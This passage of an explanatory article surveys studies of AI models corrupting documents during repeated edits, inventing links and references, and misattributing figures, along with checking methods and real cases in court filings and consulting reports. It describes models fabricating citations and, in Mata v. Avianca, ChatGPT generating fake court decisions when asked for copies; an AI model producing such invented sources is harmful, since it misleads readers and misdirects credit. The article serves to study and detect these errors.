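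Laban and colleagues also separated missing content from content that was present but wrong. If a ledger of 100 payments comes back with 95 and a score of 80, they attribute 5 of the lost points to deletion and the other 15 to corruption. Deletion caused 70–73% of the loss for the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Counting the rows would catch a missing payment but not a changed amount, so the stronger models' errors are harder to find. The researchers' method also relies on counts, so if a model drops one payment and duplicates another, the loss is recorded as corruption.

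Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost perfectly. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026) puts the average loss for Python at under 1%. Laban and colleagues link the success with code to training, which can reward a model automatically when software can check the result. Across all 52 domains, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored at least 98 in only 11.

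In an analysis of single round trips by GPT-5.2, documents full of numbers did slightly better than documents full of prose. This seems to conflict with the argument that digits are hard to copy, but files with many numbers also often have a regular, repetitive layout, which was one of the strongest predictors of a good score. A correlation from one model can't separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of the layout. It suggests, though, that a table is not necessarily riskier than a paragraph containing the same figures.

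### Longer documents, extra files and tools

Laban and colleagues tested the effect of document length by shortening one long document from each of five domains. With versions of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3 after two edits and 91.4 after 20. With versions of about 10,000 tokens, it scored 90.1 after two edits and 59.9 after 20. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 after 20. Five documents is a small sample, and the scores for lengths in between vary unevenly, but the difference between the shortest and longest versions is too large to dismiss.

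Files unrelated to the edit also lowered scores. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20. The final gain for the four models compared was between 3 and 8 points. Someone who leaves old drafts and unrelated papers in a project folder might see no effect at first.

The most disputed finding is that tools didn't help. When four GPT models could read, write and delete files and run Python code instead of returning the whole document as a reply, their final scores were on average 6 points lower than without tools. GPT-5.4 ended at 68.3 with tools and 71.5 without. Its gap was 5 points after the first round trip and 3.2 at the end, so tools don't seem to have made its later losses worse.

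In the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the programmer Simon Willison objected that reading a whole file and writing it out again is the same risky process with an extra step. Modern coding agents have commands that replace one passage or insert a line without changing the rest of the file. Another commenter added that people don't edit a document by retyping all of it from memory.

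The objection is fair for small corrections but weaker for the edits in this test, many of which reorganise the whole document. Replacing a single passage helps little when the task is to split a ledger into ten files. A short program could do more, and GPT-5.4 used code for 45% of its edits, compared with 10% for the older GPT-4.1. Microsoft Research accepts that the tools were simplified and says that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checks and specialised software. Checks are still needed with better tools. Yang reports that logs from the writing product that uses PatchWrite already contain numbers that don't match anything in the experimental records.

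Nobody appears to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. They may well do better, since scores for OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

### A new session for every edit

The main limit of DELEGATE-52 for studying grounding drift is that every edit takes place in a new session, where the model receives only the current files and one instruction. The test therefore isolates the damage done by rewriting. It does not measure the effects of a growing transcript, including self-conditioning on old replies, pressure from the user and compaction.

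The DELEGATE-52 result does show that starting a new conversation for each edit isn't enough to protect a document. Laban and colleagues expect a real conversation to make the damage worse, and the earlier finding that models do badly when instructions arrive in pieces supports them. But a conversation could also help, because the original ledger would stay in the transcript and the model could go back to it. In DELEGATE-52, the model no longer has the original after the first edit.

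The test's edits also differ from ordinary work. Half of them only undo the previous edit, which few users ask for, and splitting and merging files are among the hardest operations in the test. Twenty small corrections to a report would probably do less harm than the test measured. But some scores may be too high, because the model carried out only part of the instruction in about one edit in six, and a half-finished edit is easier to reverse.

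### Figures in repeated paraphrase

Users ask for rewording more often than for reversible edits. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions, including GPT-5.6 Sol, reduce 4,000 abstracts from the journal PNAS to bullet points and then expand the points into new abstracts. The average share of the original numbers that reappeared ranged from 74.8% for Llama 4 Maverick to 90.4% for Muse-Glimmer, a newer model from Meta.

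Those averages are too generous, because an abstract with no numbers counts as having kept 100% of them, and about a third of the abstracts had none. Leaving those out gives roughly 63% for Llama 4 Maverick and 86% for Muse-Glimmer:

(0.748 − 0.323) / 0.677 ≈ 0.63

(0.904 − 0.323) / 0.677 ≈ 0.86

Not every missing number is an error. The software counts 0.37 as lost if the model rewrites it as 37%, and the model was instructed to write an abstract that a general reader could follow, which is a reason to leave some figures out. The software also can't detect when a number stays in the text but now describes something else.

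A figure's meaning can also change while its digits stay the same. In an example from *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), an AI editor turns "roughly 1.5 percent" water into "exactly 1.5 percent". If the true value is 1.49 percent, the edit has made a correct statement false. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that this kind of overstatement builds up. As models paraphrased medical texts up to five times in a row, a growing share of the versions expressed greater certainty than the source, even when the models' randomness was turned down.

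Study results differ on whether repeated rewriting keeps moving a text further from its source. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) translated news articles back and forth between languages and found that small changes to factual details accumulated. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) had models paraphrase the same text repeatedly and found that its similarity to the original dropped with the first paraphrase and then stayed mostly stable.

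A similarity score can stay high while numbers disappear, so the second result is weak evidence that figures survive rewriting. Nakajima and Mizuno found average similarities of 0.90 to 0.95 between the original and rewritten abstracts, on a scale where two unrelated abstracts scored about 0.11. Yet by the calculation above, the same rewrites lost about 14% of the numbers with Muse-Glimmer and 37% with Llama 4 Maverick.

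Accuracy also depends on the instructions. In an earlier experiment, 15 AI agents passed a message along a chain with little distortion, but the researchers had told them to pass it on "as accurately as possible". *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a repeat of the experiment without that instruction and attributes the original accuracy to the prompt. A model asked only to make a paragraph smoother may therefore copy its contents less carefully than it could.

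## Detecting and correcting drift during a conversation

Nobody can spot drift by reading the latest answer alone, because "15%" looks as plausible as "12.4%". A checker has to compare the answer with the source or with an earlier version of the same claim. There are four checks against the source, from easiest to hardest:

1. Does the link or identifier lead to a page?
2. Do the title, authors and year match the citation?
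3. Does the source contain the figure?
4. Does the source support the claim?

The first two checks find reference failures and need only the link and the publication details, while the last two need the source's text to find content failures. When the assistant in the invented example attributes "15%" to the second paper, the citation passes the first two checks. It fails the third unless the second paper contains 15% in some other context, in which case only the fourth check can catch the error.

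### Dead and invented links

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) ran the first check on a large scale in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. Their software requests each linked page and, if it doesn't load, looks for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. They call a dead link "stale" if there is an archived copy and "hallucinated" if there isn't, since the page probably never existed.

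They checked links from ten systems that had answered a set of 100 research questions. The table shows six of them, with both rates as percentages of all links:

| System | Links | Dead | Dead, with no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
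| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Across all ten, 5.4% to 18.5% of links were dead and 3.0% to 13.3% had no archived copy.

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than ordinary assistants with search (10.7% against 4.8%). But they tested only two agents, and Google's agent supplied 73% of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than that of the average assistant with search.

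They also describe their rates of invented links as lower bounds, partly because they didn't count a page as dead if it blocked automated visitors. But they counted a real page as invented if the archive had never saved it, which raises the rates, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

A second set of 168,021 links came from three newer models answering questions written by experts in 32 fields. The share of dead links was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine. For OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, however, the links came from the part of the response that lists search results, which can include pages the answer never cites. Their rates may therefore reflect outdated search indexes as much as bad citations.

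### Letting the model fix its own links

Rao and colleagues released their checker as a free tool, urlhealth, which is 83 lines of Python. It labels a link as live, dead, probably invented or unknown. They let the three newer models use it while answering 435 of the expert questions, so that the models could replace bad links before finishing. The paper gives two sets of results, which don't agree (all figures are percentages of links):

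| Model | Dead before | Dead after, in the text | Dead or probably invented after, in the detailed results | Unknown after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20.2 |

For GPT-5.1, the 0.6% given in the text equals the share of stale links alone. Another 1.8% of links were probably invented, and including them reduces the improvement from the reported 26-fold to about sevenfold. GPT-5.1's starting rate is also nearly twice the 8.5% from the main survey, even though urlhealth defines a dead link more narrowly.

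The unknown links are mostly behind paywalls or on sites that block software. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 such links from the main survey in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the same share is dead after correction, each model has another one or two dead links per hundred. The improvement is still large, and the check doesn't need a judge model.

A link-checking tool helps only if the model acts on its results. GPT-5 nano used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, and some invented links remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction.

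The experiment doesn't show whether the replacement pages support the claims. A model may replace an invented source with a real but irrelevant one, as Qwen did in the PatchWrite test. The experiment also used only single questions, so it doesn't show whether the corrected links would stay intact if a user later asked the model to revise the text.

### Matching titles and finding figures

A working link can still lead to the wrong paper. Rao and colleagues describe an early test in which ChatGPT gave five medical references whose titles were invented and whose identification numbers belonged to unrelated papers. All five would pass a check that only tests whether the number leads to a paper.

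Software can catch faulty references by comparing their titles and authors with a catalogue. One tool, CheckIfExist, searches the CrossRef, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex catalogues. Another, CiteAudit, correctly classified 97% of references in tests its developers had generated and 90% of real cases. Very strict matching also causes errors. HalluHard's judge, for example, rejected a real article because the last page number was off by one.

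Searching the source for a figure is also easy to automate, provided the software treats "12.4%", "0.124" and "149 of 1,204" as the same result. A missing figure is a good reason to look closer, but finding the figure doesn't show that the claim is correct, because most of the unsupported claims in *Beyond fabrication* used real numbers in the wrong place.

The software also has to be able to open the source. *Verified Misguidance* could retrieve only 58% of the distinct pages that ten models had cited. About a quarter of the failures were PDFs and office documents, formats used for many research papers and official statistics.

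### Support and suitability

To decide whether a source supports a claim, a person or a judge model has to read it. *Verified Misguidance* used a judge model to build CITETRACE (May 2026), a dataset of 761,495 citations. The researchers put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from medicine to car repair, to ten models with web search. GPT-4o mini then classified each citation, which gave it three scores from 1 to 5:

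- Intent is whether the source's purpose fits the question. A sales page scores 1 for a factual question.
- Suitability is whether this type of source is credible on the subject. A forum scores 1 for medicine and 5 for programming.
- Fidelity is whether the answer matches what the source says.

A score of 1 or 2 is a failure. By that standard, 5.1% of citations failed on intent, 27.1% on suitability and 30.6% on fidelity. Models that did well on fidelity tended to do badly on suitability, as these six show (in percent):

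| Model | Fidelity failures | Suitability failures | Citations to official bodies | Citations to blogs and social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3 | 30.1 | 12.8 | 31.8 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0 | 31.5 | 13.3 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1 | 30.1 | 12.3 | 32.9 |
| Sonar | 34.1 | 30.0 | 15.8 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 8.0 | 41.8 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 42.6 | 24.6 | 19.3 | 26.0 |

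The suitability scores depend mostly on the types of source each model cites. GPT-5 cites official bodies, which score 4 or 5 on every subject, three times as often as Claude Haiku 4.5 does. Models from the same company had similar scores, so the researchers attribute most of the differences to the companies' search systems. It's less clear why models that choose better sources report them less accurately. Official documents may be longer and harder to summarise than blog posts, but the researchers didn't test this.

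Part of the gap may come from how the researchers collected the text. For Claude, they took it from the "cited_text" field, which according to Anthropic's *Citations* contains words extracted from the source. A judge that compares a source with its own words will nearly always find a match. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the judge received the last two sentences before each citation, which can include a claim the source was never meant to support. For this reason, I wouldn't rely on Claude's low failure rate.

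The trade-off remains without the two Claude models. Among the other eight, the rank correlation between the two failure rates is about −0.9, where −1 would mean the rankings are exact opposites. But those eight models come from only four companies, so the pattern may not apply to other search systems.

Better fidelity does not have to reduce suitability, either. Sonar Reasoning Pro had about half as many fidelity failures as Sonar and almost the same suitability, and GPT-5 did better than GPT-5 mini on both measures.

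Both scores are useful for detecting drift. If an assistant replaces a journal article with a blog post that repeats the same figure, fidelity stays perfect while the sourcing gets worse. CITETRACE contains only single answers, so it can't show how often this happens.

### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose a report has 100 cited claims, five of them unsupported, and a checker is right 88% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims. HalluHard's judge agreed with people about that often on whether a source supported a claim.

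| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 4.4 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Supported claims | 11.4 | 83.6 | 95 |
| All claims | 15.8 | 84.2 | 100 |

Of 100 claims, the checker flags about 16, and only about 4 of those are unsupported. Supported claims outnumber unsupported ones 19 to 1, so even a small error rate on the supported claims produces most of the warnings. Software that deleted every flagged claim would remove about 11 supported claims along with about 4 unsupported ones. The check is still useful because a person has to reread only 16 claims instead of 100, and fewer than 1% of the claims that pass are unsupported.

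Real judge models can produce even more false alarms. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them on 624 cited claims from a report on 25 topics. The researchers had altered about 60% of the claims, for example by changing a date or swapping cause and effect. The judges caught about 86% of the subtlest changes and nearly all of the obvious ones, but they also rejected 18% to 47% of the supported claims.

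The published scores are enough to work out how often the judges with the lowest and highest rejection rates accepted a bad claim. Applied to the same 100 claims, the rates give:

| Judge | Bad claims flagged, of 5 | Good claims flagged, of 95 | Flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 4.3 | 17.4 | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.9 | 44.7 | 10% |

An ordinary report would probably cause fewer false alarms, since Leung and colleagues designed theirs to be difficult. Only about 115 of the claims in their report had support, so the rejection rates are imprecise. More expensive judges weren't clearly better, since Claude Opus 4.6 cost 49 times as much per verdict as GPT-OSS-120B, but the differences between all eight judges on this check were within the margin of error.

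The reliability of judges also varies by task. In *LegalCiteTrust*, the judge's labels agreed closely with a legal expert's, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), however, one of the judges agreed very little with either human reviewer on whether biomedical verdicts were correct. Anyone planning to rely on a judge should first test it on claims they have checked by hand.

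Checking only the more suspicious claims reduces false alarms. Suppose 20 of the 100 claims have changed since the last turn, and 4 of the 5 errors are among them. If the 88% checker were run on only those 20, it would flag about five, and two-thirds of the flags would be real errors. This method requires knowing which claims changed.

### A running record

A running record is a table, kept outside the conversation, with a row for each important claim. It lists the claim, value, unit, source and the turn where the claim first appeared. For the patient example, the row might be:

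| Claim | Value | Unit | Source | First turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the trial who had the side effect | 149 of 1,204, or 12.4 | Percent of patients | First paper, results table | 2 |

The recorded value should come from the paper. If the user copies it from the assistant's first answer and that answer is wrong, later checks against the record won't catch the error. Including the exact passage from the paper also makes those checks faster.

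The user, or a program, then compares every new answer with the row. To test a rounded number, they round the recorded value to the same precision:

| New answer | Comparison with the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "About 12%" | 12.4 rounds to 12 | Pass |
| "One in eight" | 12.4% is closer to one in eight than to one in seven or one in nine | Pass |
| "15%" | 12.4 rounds to 12, or to 10 at the nearest five | Wrong value |
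| "15%", credited to the second paper | The same, and the source differs | Wrong value and wrong source |
| "12.4% of women" | The value matches but the group doesn't | Wrong group |

Each comparison uses the recorded figure, 12.4, so a series of harmless roundings can't add up to a wrong figure. Checking against the record would reveal the error in "15%" the first time it appeared, before the assistant could repeat it.

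Ordinary software can compare two numbers without a judge model. Deciding which row a sentence refers to is harder, and a model that does this will make some mistakes. A mismatch also isn't always an error, since the user may have asked about a different group of patients or the journal may have corrected the paper.

Software therefore needs rules for updating the record. In *LEDGER* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, a model extracts the facts, but fixed rules determine which value is current. The system handles only facts with one current value, so it can't store what the assistant recommended, for example. It also misses any fact the model fails to extract. As with Zahn and Chana's fact store, a record for a literature review also has to keep each source's figure separate.

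A model can answer incorrectly even when the stored record is correct. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) describes cases where the stored constraints stay consistent but the model's answer breaks them. A program that checks only the record for contradictions would miss these errors, so it also has to compare each answer with the record.

The closest test of a running record is *VISTA* (2025), which checks each turn of a dialogue against claims it has already verified. The researchers tested how well it found contradictions in 500 dialogues, half of which contained one. Giving the checker the full dialogue as well as the stored claims raised its score by 9 points out of 100 with GPT-4o and 61 with GPT-5. The claims and the dialogue each added information that the other lacked, so a record works best when the checker also has the conversation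 it came from.

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) suggests another useful column. Its record of an agent's claims lists the later steps that reuse each one, so someone who finds an error can trace where it spread. However, it analyses only finished runs and doesn't correct errors as they happen. VISTA checks for contradictions between turns but doesn't check for misquoted papers. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure whether a record of values, units and sources prevents grounding drift in a long research chat.

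### Reopening the source

When a check finds an error, having the assistant reopen the paper and quote the relevant passage is safer than objecting to the figure, because the assistant may apologise and then repeat it. Software could prompt this rereading before every answer that contains a figure or a citation.

There is good reason to expect that reopening the same source at each turn would help. Web search greatly reduced failure rates on HalluHard's research and medical questions, and restating the correct count before every message kept Serval's model from losing it. But neither experiment involved reopening the same source at each turn, and no 2025–2026 test seems to compare conversations with and without this step.

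Reopening the paper leaves the wrong answer in the transcript, where it can still cause errors, so it is better to also remove that reply if the software allows it. The correction should change only the affected sentence in the report.

### Requiring exact quotations

A user can require the AI to follow each claim with a word-for-word quotation from the source. Software can then search the source for that exact quotation, and the search will fail if even one digit has changed.

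Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested this with 14 models and 222 questions about medical guidelines. The models received the relevant sections and had to attach an exact quotation to every claim. Software checked the wording, and a judge model decided whether the quotations alone supported the whole claim. These are percentages of all claims:

| Model | With an exact quotation | Fully supported by the quotation | Fully supported after a search for missing evidence |
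|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Most models copied quotations accurately, but the quotations often supported only part of the claim. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised starting low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy. The quotation supported the aspirin and the dose but didn't mention 12 weeks.

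The last column shows that most of the missing evidence was in the sections the model had read. Claude Opus 5 often quoted too little, which is a much less serious fault than inventing the claim. It wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, but it did worse even on claims of similar length. Most models improved when Zhang and colleagues told them that the quotation had to support every point in the sentence.

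The judge agreed with one human reviewer on 91.4% of 70 claims and with the other on 88.6%, so gaps of a few points between models don't mean much. The gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 is far too large for these disagreements to explain.

In the patient example, "12.4%" alone would be a poor quotation, because the assistant could attach it to the wrong group. It would be much less likely to make that mistake with a sentence that includes the 1,204 patients, the side effect and the percentage. The study covers single answers, and no test from 2025 or 2026 seems to follow quotations over many turns. In principle, quotations should resist drift well, since software can compare each one with the original every time it appears.

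### Citation features from model providers

Anthropic offers a version of this in which the model doesn't have to copy the quotation. According to Anthropic, the software splits the supplied documents into sentences, and Claude's answer points to the ones it relies on. The software then copies out their text. Willison compares this to "deterministic quoting", Matt Yeung's earlier proposal for quotations that the model can't alter.

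Anthropic guarantees that these citations point to real places in the documents, which rules out invented sources and misquoted passages. It doesn't guarantee that the cited passage supports the claim. Claude writes the sentence that contains the citation, so it could write "15%" and cite a passage that gives the figure as 12.4%. A reader who compares the two would notice the mismatch at once.

Claude can also leave a citation out. Anthropic tells developers who fill in a list of fields with this feature to check that every field has a value and at least one citation, because either may be missing.

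Anthropic reports that, in its own evaluation, the feature was significantly more likely to cite the most relevant passages than prompts that asked for quotations. There seems to be no independent test of how it performs over a long conversation. The feature can cite only documents supplied with the request, so if compaction has removed a paper, the developer has to send it again.

### Starting again from checked notes

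When a conversation contains several errors, it may be easier to start a new one. The user checks the running record against the sources, then pastes the correct rows into a new conversation along with the papers. This removes the assistant's old mistakes and puts the necessary facts in one message.

The models Laban and Hayashi tested did much better with a complete request in a new conversation than with the same information repeated at the end of an old one. But no test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure citation accuracy in a new conversation started from checked notes.

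Restarting from notes carries any errors in them into the new session, as in DELEGATE-52. Notes that the assistant writes carry the same risk as a compaction summary, so the user should check every value and source against the original papers before pasting the notes in.

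## What citation and data errors mean for attribution and research work

Errors that nobody catches during a conversation can end up in published documents that other people rely on. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, says that references let readers check claims, give researchers credit for their work, and allow evidence to accumulate. A citation also helps assign responsibility for a wrong figure, because a reader can check the source to see whether its authors or the person citing them made the mistake.

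A reference failure keeps the reader from reaching the evidence, but the reader soon notices the problem. A content failure is easier to miss. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real court case cited for something it doesn't support will pass a database search and perhaps a quick skim.

Content failures also misdirect credit and blame. When the assistant in the patient example credits "15%" to the second paper, the first paper's authors lose credit for their finding, and the second paper's authors seem to have reported a number they never published. If the assistant had cited the first paper for "15%", that paper's authors would get credit for their finding but would also seem responsible for the assistant's error.

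### Invented references in mental-health reviews

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, tested whether a model invents more references on less familiar topics. In June 2025, they asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews of about 2,000 words, each with at least 20 citations. The reviews were on three disorders that differ in how much research and public attention they receive. For each disorder, one review was a general overview and the other covered only digital treatments.

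The researchers searched for all 176 references in Google Scholar and other databases, then compared the real ones with the correct publication details:

| Disorder | References | Invented | Real, with errors | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 68 | 4 (6%) | 23 (34%) | 41 (60%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 17 (28%) | 17 (28%) | 26 (43%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 14 (29%) | 24 (50%) | 10 (21%) |

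GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of the 35 invented references. Of those DOIs, 21 led to unrelated papers, so those 21 would pass a check that only tests whether a link works.

The effect of a narrower request was less clear. For binge eating disorder, GPT-4o invented 11 of 24 references in the review of digital treatments and 6 of 36 in the overview. For body dysmorphic disorder, it invented a larger share in the overview (10 of 31) than in the review of digital treatments (4 of 17), though that difference could be due to chance.

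Linardon and colleagues ran each request only once, so the comparison between topics depends on six replies. References in the same reply may share a cause of error, which makes the differences between topics less certain than the published significance tests suggest. The paper's abstract gives 20 fully correct references for body dysmorphic disorder, but its results table gives 10, which fits the overall total. The paper also describes "nearly two-thirds" of all citations as invented or inaccurate, but its counts give 99 of 176, or 56%.

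GPT-4o is now an old model, so the rates are out of date. The study also didn't measure how often the real papers supported the claims attached to them.

### Audits of published papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked whether the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers appeared in scholarly databases. Some real references never match because they contain typing errors or cite obscure sources. The researchers therefore used the rate of unmatched references before language models came into wide use as a baseline and counted only the excess.

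Four large archives received an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025. The data ended in August, so part of that figure is a projection. The estimated rates ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a biology archive, to 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares this study with a *Lancet* audit of biomedical papers in PubMed Central. The audit found at least one fabricated reference in 1 of every 2,828 papers in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026.

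Both audits found a steep rise in fabricated references, but their estimates of its size differ. The Lancet audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about 1.4 per affected paper. With roughly 50 references per paper, the audit's 2025 rate is about 0.006% of references. Zhao and colleagues' rate for the same archive is 0.27%, more than 40 times as high.

Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. The Lancet audit verified only references with a DOI or PubMed number, so it would miss invented ones with neither. The excess that Zhao and colleagues found could include real works that the databases hadn't indexed, if papers now cite more of them. The true rate may well lie between the two estimates.

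False alarms can outnumber real errors in these audits, as they can with judge models. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported a phantom citation rate of 17% in surveys of AI research. After checking the papers' source files, the researchers attributed that figure to how they had extracted and classified citations, and revised it to 0.14%. Badalova and Mayr tested five checking tools on 104 references, and each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 sound ones.

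Peer review catches few of these errors. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, where three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints through to journal publication and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions.

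Invented references also distort credit. In arXiv papers, Zhao and colleagues found that the researchers they could identify in invented references had on average 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references. The real references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent authors. If AI recommendations are the cause, they may shift far more credit through real references than through invented ones, because the real ones are much more numerous.

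Google Scholar increasingly lists invented works because other papers cite them. This weakens any check that looks only for a matching title. Zhao and colleagues' method accepts a title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so an invented work with enough citations would count as real.

These figures all exclude real papers cited for claims that don't appear in them, a problem Zhao and colleagues consider more common and harder to detect.

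### Court filings

Legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus some where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

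New cases seem to be declining, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes this largely to better models and tools.

The latest figures will probably rise, because cases can enter the database long after the decision. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390 cases, which leaves 944 from earlier years. The database contained only 690 cases in mid-December 2025, and decisions from the last two weeks of that year are unlikely to account for the other 254.

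Courts may also be missing subtler errors. In February, the Fifth Circuit, a US appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

Citation errors can be hard to remove. In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, described in Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), a lawyer used AI to revise a brief and didn't verify its citations. After the other side objected to invented quotations, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

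In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known early case, lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and opposing counsel questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, partly because the lawyers had defended the false cases instead of correcting them.

### The KPMG report

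In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on customer service and AI agents. *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 13 June 2026 that the firm had withdrawn it after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others disputed its claims about them. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, the Financial Times verified the errors.

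The main analysis is GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*. GPTZero rated the report's 45 references for accuracy, then rated whether the sources it could identify supported KPMG's claims. Combining the two sets of ratings gives:

| Reference | Number | Source supports claim | Partly supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered, but traceable | 28 | 11 | 5 | 12 |
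| Untraceable | 12 | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |

Most of the references were garbled versions of real sources, with a wrong title or author, but 11 of those sources supported the claims they were cited for. Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim. Checking titles and authors would therefore have done little to show whether KPMG's claims were true.

Some of the mismatches are obvious once someone opens the source. KPMG cited a Microsoft customer story as evidence that the Dutch telecoms company KPN used AI agents, but the "agents" in the story were human staff. For similar claims about a Japanese railway, it cited a 2019 press release that didn't mention AI.

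GPTZero sells a citation checker, so it benefits from finding errors, and some of its ratings are debatable. It rated one source as partial support because a human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a poor source, but a source's quality is a separate issue from whether it supports the claim. The objections from the organisations KPMG described are stronger evidence that the claims were false.

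The KPMG report also said that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority, citing "KPMG research". In KPMG's own survey of chief executives, published the same month, the figure for a similar statement was 71%, and in the previous year's survey it was 64%. GPTZero couldn't trace the 55% figure, but news stories repeated it, and ChatGPT and Gemini have cited the report.

A report that EY Canada recalled in May 2026 had a clearer data error. According to AB magazine, its summary valued the world's loyalty points at over $200 billion, of which 30–50%, or $60–100 billion, remained unused. Later pages gave over $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone, a contradiction that a reader could have caught without opening any source.

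### How often people check

Outsiders found the errors in the KPMG report. An outside researcher also flagged the errors in a $290,000 report that Deloitte wrote for the Australian government (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). Melendez (2026), in *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, sees the court cases as part of a broader pattern of people trusting AI's work instead of checking it.

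These cases can't show how often people check citations, because a lawyer who looks up a false citation and deletes it never appears in Charlotin's database. Measuring that would require logs of which links people open. The cases also can't show whether a citation makes readers trust an answer regardless of its accuracy. To test this, researchers would have to show different readers the same answer with supporting citations, irrelevant ones or none.

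Zhao and colleagues have some indirect evidence about who checks references. On arXiv, papers with invented references had senior authors with 62.1% fewer earlier publications than comparable papers did, and larger teams had lower rates of invented references. Experienced researchers may be more likely to notice an unfamiliar title, and a larger team has more people who might look. The difference in experience could also arise because less experienced authors use AI more.

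### What finished documents cannot show

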